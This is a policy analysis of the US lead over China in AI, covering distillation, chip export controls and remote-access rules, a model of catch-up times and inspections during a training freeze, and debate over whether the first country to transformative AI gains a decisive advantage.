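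ChinaTalk suspects that spillover as a whole is worth more than 6.5 months, since distillation is only one part of it. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months of its release, with little public information. American developers also learn from Chinese innovations, and spillover that helps both sides equally doesn't narrow the lead. But ChinaTalk judges that far more of the innovations are American, so the exchange favours China.

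American companies began to close this channel in the autumn of 2026 by hiding more of their models' reasoning and getting better at detecting bulk collection. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that the amount of data harvested fell by 90% to 99%, and that the changes may cost it 5% to 7% of its revenue. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its defences. Coding will be the hardest skill to protect, because customers have to be able to see the code they are paying for. ChinaTalk believes it is also the skill in which China has copied most and come closest to matching the US.

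Even with no defences against it, distillation helps followers less as the gap closes, because less is left to copy. Spillover therefore helps most when the lead is long, which tends to keep the lead near a steady length. The lead has shown no clear trend since early 2025, which fits this explanation but would also fit others. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, seems to have seen the same limit. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that he banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly because copying Claude would at best keep closing the gap and would hardly ever put ByteDance ahead.

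If the defences hold, the lead should grow gradually from seven months towards IFP's 13. Even if Chinese progress stopped altogether, the lead would grow by only one month per month.

### Chips and electricity made in China

China's chip makers are short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it busy. The United States banned its sale to China in December 2024. Only about 16% of the AI chips Huawei is making in 2026 use Chinese memory, according to 80,000 Hours, and the rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. China's chip makers also lack the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits onto chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and the American and Dutch governments have kept them out of China since 2019.

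Chinese chips have still improved. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found Chinese hardware closing the gap on several measures of processing and data transfer, though they saw large bottlenecks ahead. This is consistent with Anthropic's figures for Huawei, because a company can design a better chip and still be unable to make many of them. The improvement may be slowing, since AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* notes that Huawei itself forecasts slower progress than Nvidia's. Wang thinks Chinese chips will need at least another decade to come close to competing with the leading American ones.

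China has the advantage in electricity. It has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with about 200 in the United States, and SAN's *The US is winning the AI race* gives the same ten-to-one ratio for 2025 alone. Cheap power would let Chinese companies run large numbers of inefficient chips, but they don't currently have that many. Qian warns against mistaking resources for useful capabilities.

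Power may matter sooner as a limit on the Americans. SAN cites an International Energy Agency forecast that American data centres will need 426 terawatt-hours by 2030, about 9% of the country's electricity and an average of about 49 gigawatts. If American companies can't connect new data centres fast enough, some of the chips they buy will sit idle, and the compute ratio will rise more slowly than the sales figures suggest.

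### American chips in Chinese hands

80,000 Hours reports that American chips will provide about two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy the chips that the rules allow, smuggle others, and above all rent time on chips in data centres abroad.

Legal chip sales to China could have changed the balance most. In January 2026 the US government approved exports to China of Nvidia's H200, which has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C and 50% more memory bandwidth. A month earlier, Carnegie had argued that the number sold mattered more than the decision to sell, since a few hundred thousand H200-class chips would help China much less than several million. It cited an IFP estimate that China would buy more than two million in a year if unrestrained. Beijing then told its AI companies to hold off buying, to protect its own chip industry. Chinese companies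 therefore seem to have bought far fewer chips under the licences than either supporters or critics expected, although they have bought more than a million of Nvidia's less powerful graphics cards this year.

Smuggling is harder to measure. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Enforcement can reduce smuggling. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

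The export controls led Chinese companies to rent American chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Southeast Asian countries rose up the list of importers of advanced American chips as companies there built data centres to serve Chinese customers. The best-known Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, may have been trained in one of these data centres. Chris McGuire, in Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, relays the White House's claim that Moonshot trained it on banned American chips in Thailand.

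On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule aimed at remote access to advanced chips. Suppliers now need a licence to send these chips to a data centre anywhere that gives companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The largest models need tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, so the limit is low enough to rule out renting for a frontier training run. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, with an exemption for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

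The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Most of its effect should therefore come after mid-February 2027. At the upper limit, if China lost every American chip it uses, its compute would fall to a third and the ratio of US to Chinese compute would triple. By IFP's conversion, the lead would then grow by about five months, or about two and a half if distillation closes half of any gap. Ending rental alone would do less, since chips already in China would stay there.

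The rule may not last, because a court could strike it down or the administration could give it up in a negotiation. The Commerce Department had told companies that its regulations did not cover renting out computing power, and it had supported a bill to give it that authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets the new rule as an expansion of the department's powers. The department now maintains that such rentals have been illegal since 2023, which will surprise companies that relied on its earlier advice. WilmerHale also sees signs of a split inside the government, because the announcement credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

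Some effects may already be visible. In late November Tom's Hardware cited a Reuters report that Z.ai had delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and a Bloomberg report that Asian data centres had spare computing capacity. Existing providers still had nearly three months to comply, so most of this would have to be the result of earlier enforcement or of suppliers acting in advance. One delayed model is weak evidence, though it fits what the controls' supporters predicted.

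### Whether the controls undermine themselves

The main objection to export controls is that they create the competitor they are meant to hold back. The argument is that Chinese developers who can't get Nvidia chips buy from Huawei, which then earns more, learns about faults in its software from its customers, and makes better chips. Eventually China has a supply chain that Washington can't restrict. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, wanted to sell China more chips so that its developers would keep using American technology. Nvidia would have profited from those sales, as 80,000 Hours points out. DeepSeek is now doing what he feared, moving its software from Nvidia's programming platform to Huawei's.

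Anthropic replies that Beijing started its big chip programmes years before the controls. Just Security likewise describes China's efforts to stop depending on Nvidia as part of its national strategy, but adds that they also protect China against changes in American policy. When Washington offered the H200, which was better than any chip China could make, Beijing told its companies to wait, so its push for self-sufficiency evidently doesn't depend on whether American chips are for sale today. But years of controls may have helped convince Chinese leaders that they could never rely on an American supplier, and loosening the controls in 2026 would not undo that.

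A stronger reply is that extra demand can't help Huawei much in the near term. The Institute for Progress expects even Huawei's peak production to fall well short of Chinese demand. Shortages of chipmaking machines and memory limit Huawei's output, so a ban that sends it more customers mostly adds to its backlog. For the same reason, American chips sold to China would add to the country's total compute and replace few Chinese chips.

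RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) concludes that the controls have substantially slowed China, despite slow and patchy enforcement. It argues that controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run. A determined company can gather enough chips for one good model and still have too few for its experiments and customers. The arrival of strong Chinese models such as R1 and K3 therefore does not necessarily mean that the controls have failed.

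Much of the disagreement is about timing. The controls deny China compute now, while the Chinese supply chain they may encourage would take perhaps a decade to compete. If transformative AI arrives around 2028, as Anthropic expects, the controls will almost certainly have widened the US lead by then. If it arrives in the late 2030s, Huang's argument becomes much stronger, because the controls could widen the lead for ten years and then shrink it.

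### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's May 2026 paper uses these forces to describe two scenarios for 2028. In the first, Washington has stopped chip smuggling and foreign rental, disrupted distillation and promoted American AI at home and abroad. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. When American developers release a model with a large new capability in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the second, Washington has left the gaps open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China uses them faster in its economy and armed forces. Cheap, adequate data centres from Huawei and Alibaba spread through poorer countries.

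The paper gives no probabilities, and in both scenarios American policy decides the outcome. It includes no scenario in which Washington does everything Anthropic recommends and China keeps up anyway. Because Anthropic has a commercial interest in these policies, the 12-to-24-month figure needs checking against other evidence, though that interest doesn't make the forecast wrong.

IFP's conversion from compute ratios to months of lead can be used to check Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months. If distillation stopped completely, a 12-month lead would require a compute ratio of about 13 to one, which is less than the leading American developers have now, and a 24-month lead would require about 170 to one. If distillation continues to be worth 6.5 months, the required ratios are about 52 and 670 to one. A 12-month lead is therefore within reach if the new defences work, but a 24-month lead looks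 out of reach by 2028 unless something other than compute slows China down. Anthropic's figure of 11 to one under tighter controls converts to a lead of about 11 months, although that figure compares the compute of countries and the conversion is based on the compute of developers.

For China's lag to grow from seven months to 12 over two years, it would have to make 19 months of American progress in 24 months. For the lag to reach 24 months, it would have to make only seven months of progress in the same period. Nothing in the record since 2023 resembles a two-year slowdown of that size.

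The forces widening the lead were stronger at the end of 2026 than in the spring. Nvidia was increasing its production lead over Huawei, Washington had restricted the largest source of American compute, and American developers had started to limit distillation. A lead of eight to 11 months at the end of 2027 seems more likely than one below six. That judgement has a wide margin of error and relies on two measures that are only weeks or months old. If both fail, the most reasonable forecast is that the lead will stay about the same, since a rising compute ratio widens it slowly and spillover offsets some of the gain. A substantial decline would probably require a change in American policy, a Chinese breakthrough in chip making, or a new training method that needs much less compute.

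### What would show growth or erosion by the end of 2027

The observations below would move the forecast. The thresholds for the lag are far apart because estimates of the lead are so imprecise.

| Observation | Sign of growth | Sign of erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Average Chinese lag on Epoch's index during 2027 | Ten months or more | Four months or less |
| First Chinese model to match Mythos Preview, released in April 2026 | None by July 2027 | One by January 2027 |
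| Huawei's production of computing power, compared with Nvidia's | 2% or less | Well above 4% |
| Huawei AI chips with Chinese-made memory | Still a small minority | More than half |
| The November rule on remote access | Few licences, and courts uphold it | Many licences, or a court strikes it down |
| Sales of H200-class chips to China | A few hundred thousand at most | Several million |
| Data that Chinese companies harvest from American models | Stays near its reduced level | Returns to its level of mid-2026 |

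The dates for matching Mythos Preview fall on either side of scaling01's projection of March 2027. A match outside January to June would be surprising, but people have drawn the wrong conclusion from a single model release before.

Chips, licences and harvested data will signal a change in the lead earlier than test scores will. A developer that loses rented compute in February 2027 may already have finished training the model it releases in April, so the new rule's effect on Chinese models would probably not show up until the second half of the year. Good Chinese results that spring would therefore be weak evidence about whether the rule was working.

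## Working out what a freeze would preserve

If the United States and China both stopped training stronger models tomorrow, the United States would keep its lead of six or seven months. How well that lead would protect it depends on how fast China could catch up if it started training again, openly or in secret. The simplest way to find out is to assume that only the United States stops and work out when China would draw level. Gan did this in November 2026, then used the answer to estimate how long a US-China agreement could last.

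### How long a leader could stand still

In Gan's model the follower makes progress in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount of capability each month, *a*. It also learns from the leader, and this spillover closes a fixed share, δ, of whatever gap remains. If the gap is G, the follower's speed is

*a* + δG.

When the leader stops, the follower's own research goes on as before, but there is less to copy each month. The follower therefore covers the last part of the distance more slowly than the first. If the gap was G₀ when the leader stopped, the catch-up time in months is

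T* = ln(1 + *u*) / δ, where *u* = δG₀ / *a*.

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and *u* is the ratio of the follower's progress from spillover to its progress from its own research when the leader stopped. If *u* is 4, the follower was getting four times as much progress from the leader as from its own work.

Before the stop, a follower that was keeping pace moved at *a* + δG₀, so the lead was G₀ / (*a* + δG₀) months. Dividing the catch-up time by the lead gives

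T* / lead = (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*,

which depends only on *u*. Gan's main case has a lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12, a ratio of two. That requires a *u* of about 3.9, which means that spillover was providing *u* / (1 + *u*), or about 80%, of the follower's progress.

The table follows this case through the year, measuring the gap in months of the leader's earlier progress.

| Months since the leader stopped | Remaining gap | Follower's speed, compared with before |
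|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 months | 100% |
| 3 | 3.5 months | 67% |
| 6 | 1.9 months | 45% |
| 9 | 0.7 months | 30% |
| 12 | 0 months | 20% |

The follower covers more than two-thirds of the distance in the first six months and needs another six for the rest.

The 12 months is an assumption taken from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead at four to eight months. Gan treated both figures as judgements and worked backwards to find how much spillover would make them consistent. Because the 80% was derived from the 12 months rather than measured, citing it as evidence for the 12 months would be circular. The 80% is also sensitive to the size of the lead. If catching up takes a year, a four-month lead implies that 94% of the follower's progress comes from spillover, and an eight-month lead implies 58%.

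Without spillover, a follower that had been keeping pace would continue at the same speed and catch up in about six months, the length of the lead. The other six months before it catches up come entirely from the assumption about spillover.

Measurements of compute suggest that a catch-up time of 12 months is too long. In Gan's full version of the model, where research speeds up as compute grows and models improve, spillover provides 81% of the follower's initial progress, and the follower's own research is equivalent to only 1.7% of the leader's compute. Chinese developers have about 6% of American developers' compute by the Institute for Progress's ratio of 16 to one, and 11% by Parrack's ratio of nine to one. When Gan tried a stronger follower, whose own research was equivalent to about 7% of the leader's compute, it caught up in 9.1 months. Eight or nine months therefore fits the measured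 compute better than 12, if Chinese developers get as much out of a chip as American ones do and if Gan is right that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research.

Washington could lengthen the catch-up time by slowing China's own research or by reducing spillover. In Gan's main case, a 10% cut in either adds about 0.6 months. Halving spillover raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9.

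China's own research also depends partly on American chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese companies rent abroad about a fifth of their compute, and a third of the compute they could use to train their most advanced models. Losing that third would add a little over a month to the catch-up time in Gan's model. The six months in the title refer to the lead in compute, not to catch-up time. ChinaTalk is unsure whether the Commerce Department will enforce the November rule, since President Trump got Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang a week after the rule came out.

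In a passage Qian quotes, Amodei argues that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead. Gan's result makes that limit look too strict, because democracies have room to slow down by more than that whenever spillover matters. But the extra room may be only two or three months, and Amodei's rule has the advantage that it doesn't depend on a number nobody has measured.

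### How far a leader could slow down

A leader that paces its development has more room than one that stops. If it moves at a steady speed ν, the gap drifts towards

(ν − *a*) / δ.

The follower can overtake only if the leader progresses more slowly than the follower would through its own research alone. In the 12-month case, the follower's own research runs at about a fifth of the leader's full speed, so the leader could slow down by almost 80% and stay ahead indefinitely.

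At half speed, however, its lead would shrink from six months of full-speed progress to about 2.2 months, and the catch-up time would fall from 12 months to just under seven. A country that spent two years pacing and then decided it had to stop would already have lost much of the time it had before a rival caught up.

The limit looks even more generous in terms of compute, because cutting research compute by three-quarters only halves the speed of research. In Gan's full model, a leader at full speed puts 50% of its compute into making models more capable, and it could cut that share to 0.86% without losing its lead. A leader stays ahead as long as it does at least as much research as its rival does without help, and a country with many times its rival's compute can do that with a small share of its own. But the 0.86% depends on the assumed 12-month catch-up time. With the stronger follower,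 the same formula gives about 3.6%.

AI Futures Project has proposed that developers spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, which would leave 5% for making models more capable. Gan finds that a leader following a similar rule keeps its lead, but the catch-up time drops to 4.5 months at its lowest. Against the stronger follower, 5% would be uncomfortably close to the limit.

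The timing of the slowdown also matters. AI Futures Project would ideally have the government cap the risk each company may run per month. It favors this because the cap slows companies most near the end, when models are most dangerous and extra time is most valuable. In Gan's model, slowing down then also exposes the leader most. Under a risk cap, the follower comes within six weeks of catching up, when both countries have extremely powerful models.

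A cap that makes sense for a country with no rivals can backfire when a rival is close behind, as Gan's illustrative figures show. The cap reduces the chance of a catastrophe from the leader's own models from 75% to 65%, if one ignores the follower. But once the follower is racing alongside, the chance of a catastrophe from either country rises from 80% to 97%. These probabilities are assumed, but the mechanism doesn't depend on their exact size.

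ChinaTalk compares two policies milder than a freeze. One limits what developers can put into research, such as compute or the use of AI to automate it. The other only delays the release of finished models. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on inputs would eliminate a sizable part of the US lead, but probably not all of it. The Institute for Progress's conversion from compute to months gives a similar result. Assuming distillation closes half of any gap, if the leading American developers cut their research compute to a quarter, their advantage in research compute would fall from 16 times to four times, and their lead would fall from about six and a half months to about three.

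ChinaTalk argues that delaying releases would do less harm and might even widen the US lead. If American companies held each model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have six months less of new material to learn from, which is about as much as they currently gain from distillation and similar methods. American companies would lose revenue, but in ChinaTalk's view, not all of it would go to Chinese competitors.

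Lags counted from release dates would give a different impression. Suppose the true American lead is nine months, but release dates already fail to show two of them. An extra six-month release delay would at first make the visible lead look like one month. Washington might then abandon the policy because it appeared to be failing.

Delays also do nothing to prevent theft. AI Futures Project warns that American companies' security could not withstand a determined government, so if they race to build a very powerful model, China might steal it soon afterwards. A company that slowed down and spent the time on security could end up further ahead. This is a good argument for slowing down, provided the companies do the security work.

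### Whether China would slow down too

ChinaTalk describes a common intuition that if the United States slows down, China will continue at roughly its present rate and take the lead. *America First*, a Substack essay from the summer of 2026, instead explores the possibility that Chinese developers make progress mainly by copying American models, in which case American companies could slow AI progress worldwide by themselves, without a treaty. The essay calls this speculation and notes that nobody knows how much of a typical Chinese model's ability comes from American ones.

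tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability in a way that would help to answer this. The homegrown part comes from Chinese compute, talent and data. The part derived from the United States includes smuggled chips and the use of American models as research assistants, as well as spillover. What matters for pacing is how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down, and today's gap doesn't reveal that.

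In Gan's model, these opposing views are the two extremes of *u*. If *u* is zero, China carries on as before and catches up in six months. If *u* is very large, China almost stalls just short of the American frontier. Anywhere in between, China slows down when America does, but never below the speed of its own research. Both views are therefore partly right, because China slows down in the first few months after an American stop but eventually overtakes.

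Autumn 2026 provided some evidence of where China falls between these extremes, because American developers had just made their models harder to copy. A shortage of chips is one reason for Z.ai's delays, but *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, cites one person familiar with the matter who blamed better safeguards against distillation for part of the delay to GLM-5.5, which was due in November. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute.

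These accounts come from anonymous sources, and the two pressures arrived so close together that their effects are hard to separate. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan expects that losing distillation would make post-training and the updates between flagship models harder, while losing compute would disrupt the flagships' pretraining.

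There is evidence on the other side too. Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3 and credits changes to the model's architecture. Z.ai still released GLM-5.4 in November, and claims that a new design lets it match models about three or four times its size. ChinaTalk doubts the claim that scarcity makes Chinese developers more inventive. It cites Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who argues that developers with little compute have no obvious advantage in finding better methods, since they can run fewer experiments.

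An American freeze on training would deprive Chinese developers of new models to copy, but the existing models would stay on sale, and developers could keep copying those until there was nothing left to copy. A crackdown on distillation would slow the copying itself. If the United States wanted as much time as possible, it would have to do both.

I think the evidence favours neither extreme, and a catch-up time of seven to twelve months covers most of the plausible range between them.

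### What happens to a frozen lead

If China stops as well, the gap between the two countries' models stays the same, but their chip stocks keep growing. Under Gan's assumption that compute doubles every six months, research capacity doubles every year. If the follower secretly resumed training after a year, it would start from the same model but do its own research twice as fast, or four times as fast if it resumed after two years.

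| When the follower breaks out | Gan's main case | Follower with about 7% of the leader's compute | Follower that gets no spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of the freeze | 12.0 months | 9.1 months | 6.0 months |
| After one year | 8.6 months | 5.9 months | 3.3 months |
| After two years | 5.7 months | 3.6 months | 1.7 months |

The catch-up time falls more slowly in the main case because most of that follower's progress comes from spillover, which doesn't grow with its compute.

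A freeze therefore keeps the leader ahead, but the time the follower would need to catch up shrinks as the freeze goes on. Suppose inspectors reliably discover cheating within ten months. In the main case, that would be fast enough at the start of the freeze, when the follower needs 12 months to catch up. If the follower started cheating a year later, it would need only 8.6 months, and the inspectors could report it more than a month too late. These figures are optimistic in one respect, because Gan assumes that a country keeping to the agreement does no research on capabilities. Better algorithms found during the freeze would shorten the catch-up time further.

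AI Futures Project compares the idle compute to dry tinder. In Gan's scenario, going from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field takes 18 months at full speed. After a three-year freeze, with 64 times as much compute, it would take the leader less than four months. So a freeze that ended badly could lead to a faster race than the one it interrupted.

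### Why closer rivals need more inspections

Gan then asks whether two governments would keep to such an agreement. Both prefer a mutual freeze to a race, but each would do better still by advancing while the other waited. Inspections can deter this if they are likely enough to catch a cheat while the other side still has time to respond. The required rate of inspection findings, *m*, is

*m* ≥ ξ / *w*,

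where *w* is the time available to respond, in months, and ξ measures how tempting it is to cheat. Halving the time doubles the monitoring needed. Each government also has a limit to what it will pay for monitoring, which is whatever it gains from having a freeze instead of a race.

With the payoffs Gan chose, both governments can accept the cost of enough inspections as long as the time to respond is at least 6.9 months. In the main case, the time to respond falls to that level after 18.9 months, and from then on each government would rather race than pay. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could never start. The agreement would be about four months shorter if the leader needed one month to restart its own programme.

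Month 18.9 is too uncertain a date to plan a treaty around. Gan says there is no evidence to guide the choice of values that the two countries place on survival and control, and changing those values changes the date considerably. The standard of deterrence is also low, because it requires only that cheating not be worth the gamble on average. At the minimum level of monitoring, a follower that cheated would still have a 68% chance of going undetected until it was too late. A government that wanted to be confident of catching its rival would need far more inspections.

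The risk of catastrophe also makes it harder to enforce the agreement by threatening to restart the race. If a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, as in Gan's scenario, a leader that catches its rival cheating may prefer to let the cheating continue. The rival knows this, so it has little to fear from being caught. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research during the freeze, and by month 10.4 the agreement has become too expensive to monitor.

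The comparison between distant and close rivals holds despite these doubts. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up at the start of a freeze. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main case. With Gan's payoffs, an agreement with such a rival couldn't begin unless monitoring became much cheaper. Even the follower with 7% of the leader's compute would shorten the agreement from 18.9 months to eight.

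If the two countries were equal, any secret progress would put the cheating country ahead. Whether an agreement could hold would then depend on how large a lead a country needs before it gains anything that matters. No agreement works with Gan's payoffs if a six-month lead is enough, but one could last about a year if the lead has to be 12 months.

How well a freeze protects a leader whose lead is shrinking depends on why it is shrinking. If the rival is catching up because it has more chips and better researchers, it can also break out of the freeze quickly, so the freeze will protect the leader least when the leader most wants one. If the rival is gaining mainly by copying, a freeze protects the leader better, because a frozen leader produces nothing new to copy. A leader facing a rival with growing resources would do better to propose a freeze early, while it still has a long lead and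 perhaps sees little need for one.

If the follower's compute doubled once a year instead of twice, the catch-up time in the main case would still be more than 8.6 months after two years of freeze. Export controls would thus be worth more during a freeze than Gan's main case suggests, at least while China depends on foreign chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. Gan also finds that if both countries commit to the same amount of safety research and let inspectors check it, the agreement could last until month 25.5, because a safer freeze is worth more to both.

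A follower that overtakes the leader may also not stay ahead. In Gan's main case, a follower that broke out of the freeze on the first day and met no response for three years would overtake the leader after 12 months. The leader would still be the first to build AI that surpasses the best human experts, at month 39.6, because the follower would have nobody left to copy and far less compute than the leader. Such a breakout does lasting damage only if the follower can use its temporary lead before the leader restarts and passes it.

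## Judging whether the first to transformative AI gains a decisive advantage

Many people who want America to race expect the first country with transformative AI to gain a decisive advantage and then keep everyone else from catching up. If they're right, a lead of a few months when transformative AI arrives could matter more than a lead of several years at any other time, and a country might have reason to race even while its lead is shrinking.

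### How a lead could become dominance

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that a project has a "decisive strategic advantage" if its advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025). *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) summarises his argument that leading projects have usually been a few months to a few years ahead of the next one, and that such a gap matters more the faster AI improves. A project that began its own rapid improvement shortly after the leader could still be far behind when the leader reached superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task.

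Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied this to the United States and China in 2024, in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He claimed that a lead of a couple of years on superintelligence would mean complete military dominance, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved fast enough. Forethought, a research group, later examined a slower and more peaceful route to a decisive advantage, in which the leading country's economy outgrows the rest of the world's.

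All three start from a lead in models and need four further steps:

1. The leader uses its better models to speed up its own AI research.
2. Its lead grows, because rivals can't copy or steal the results fast enough.
3. The larger lead gives it economic or military superiority.
4. It uses that superiority to stop rivals from catching up.

A claim that depends on four plausible steps can still be improbable. If each step had an 80% chance of happening, given the ones before it, all four would have a 41% chance of happening. At 60% per step, the chance would be 13%. Nobody knows the real probabilities.

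A lead can also be valuable without being decisive. A country whose models are better at hacking, engineering and intelligence analysis has an advantage even if its rival catches up a year later. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a decisive advantage as one that the leader can consolidate and maintain indefinitely, which is a much higher standard.

### Why a month could be worth more later

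The value of a seven-month lead depends on how much the leader improves in seven months. If capability doubles every *D* months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(7/*D*).

| Capability doubles every | Advantage from a seven-month lead |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.5 times |
| 4 months | 3.4 times |
| 1 month | 128 times |

These doubling times are only illustrations. "Capability" here means some quantity that can sensibly double, such as the amount of research a model can do in a day. The benchmarks behind today's estimates of the lead don't measure such a quantity.

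The table also assumes that the lead stays at seven months when progress speeds up. If both countries sped up at the same time, the lead would shorten. The advantage reaches 128 only if each country has to wait for its own models to become good enough to speed up research, because the leader would then have seven months of faster progress before the other country sped up.

Power doesn't rise in proportion to AI capability. A model that is 128 times better at research doesn't give its owner 128 times as many ships or submarines, because people still have to build factories, run physical experiments and decide to trust the results. But a small improvement might be enough to break into a previously secure network, so power could sometimes rise faster than capability.

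### Whether AI research speeds itself up

The best attempt to test the first step is by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Better algorithms produce better models, which help researchers find still better algorithms. But the easiest discoveries come first, so each improvement is harder to find than the last. Cunningham and colleagues ask which effect is stronger. They call progress a self-sustaining acceleration if it would keep speeding up even with no growth in the number of researchers or the amount of compute. In their simplest calibrated model, this happens if

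*r* × *e* × *c* > 1.

Here *r* is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled every year, so *r* is about 1. The term *c* is how much a model improves as its algorithms become more efficient. It is about 6.5, which means that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points on Epoch AI's index, the ECI. The last term, *e*, is how much each extra ECI point adds to research effort. For the product of the three terms to exceed 1, *e* has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15% per point.

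Nobody has measured *e* directly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is probably too high, and even that figure is below the threshold of 15% per point, which would have required a roughly tenfold rise in productivity.

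I would not put much weight on the gap between 9% and 15%. The paper's estimates of algorithmic progress include tenfold a year as well as tripling. Using tenfold and changing nothing else, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so the loop would already be strong enough. But research effort has probably grown faster than threefold lately, which would raise the threshold again. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the latest points may have added more than the first. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

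Several things could weaken the loop as it speeds up. OpenAI spent about 90% of its research compute in 2024 on work other than final training runs, mostly experiments. If a developer had ten times as many AI researchers, they would all be waiting for the same chips. AI may also be good at improving only some parts of training. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost and AI makes one of them free. The total cost halves, and then progress stops until someone improves the other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise warns that a feedback loop doesn't by itself imply runaway growth.

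A temporary acceleration might still be enough for a decisive advantage, since the leader would need to be far ahead only long enough to use its lead. But the acceleration could also be narrow. It would probably come first in work that a computer can easily check, such as software, mathematics and the optimisation of algorithms, so a country's AI could become excellent at programming but only slightly better at designing weapons.

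The self-improvement loop may also extend beyond one country. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several organisations that share their improvements, and finds that the whole field can become self-amplifying even if no single organisation would be on its own. That would speed up everyone, so the leader would gain less of an advantage. In the same model, a system can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress accelerate, so governments might have little warning.

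Forecasts of whether AI progress will speed up differ widely. In August 2025 a group of experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines chips with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 8%. Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance at 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor. Even if he is right, that wouldn't show that the first developer gains a decisive advantage, because a system that builds its successor without help might take as long as people do.

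### Whether the leader could keep its gains to itself

Even if the leader's research speeds up, its rivals may be able to copy the results. In a guest contribution to Katja Grace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano notes that new technologies usually spread, and that small groups with a technical edge eventually lose to larger ones. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. His objection is much stronger against a company than against a country, because the United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and tripling that would match everyone else combined.

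*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) disputes the idea that the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) has a finishing line. AGI here means AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. If capability comes in many small levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Reaching AGI first would then not be enough to dominate a rival. The leader would need a big lead in capability, which is harder to get if the rival can distil the leader's models by training its own on their outputs.

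Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, replies that AI wouldn't have to advance in a sudden leap for one group to gain a decisive advantage. He argues by analogy with historical cases and describes the result as at best one argument among many. Gan's model of spillover gives this some support. In its main case, the follower closes a fixed share of the gap each month. If the leader alone became ten times as fast, its lead would eventually settle at about 7.4 months, up only slightly from six. But the leader would be making ten times as much progress in each of those months, so the gap in capability would be about 12 times as large.

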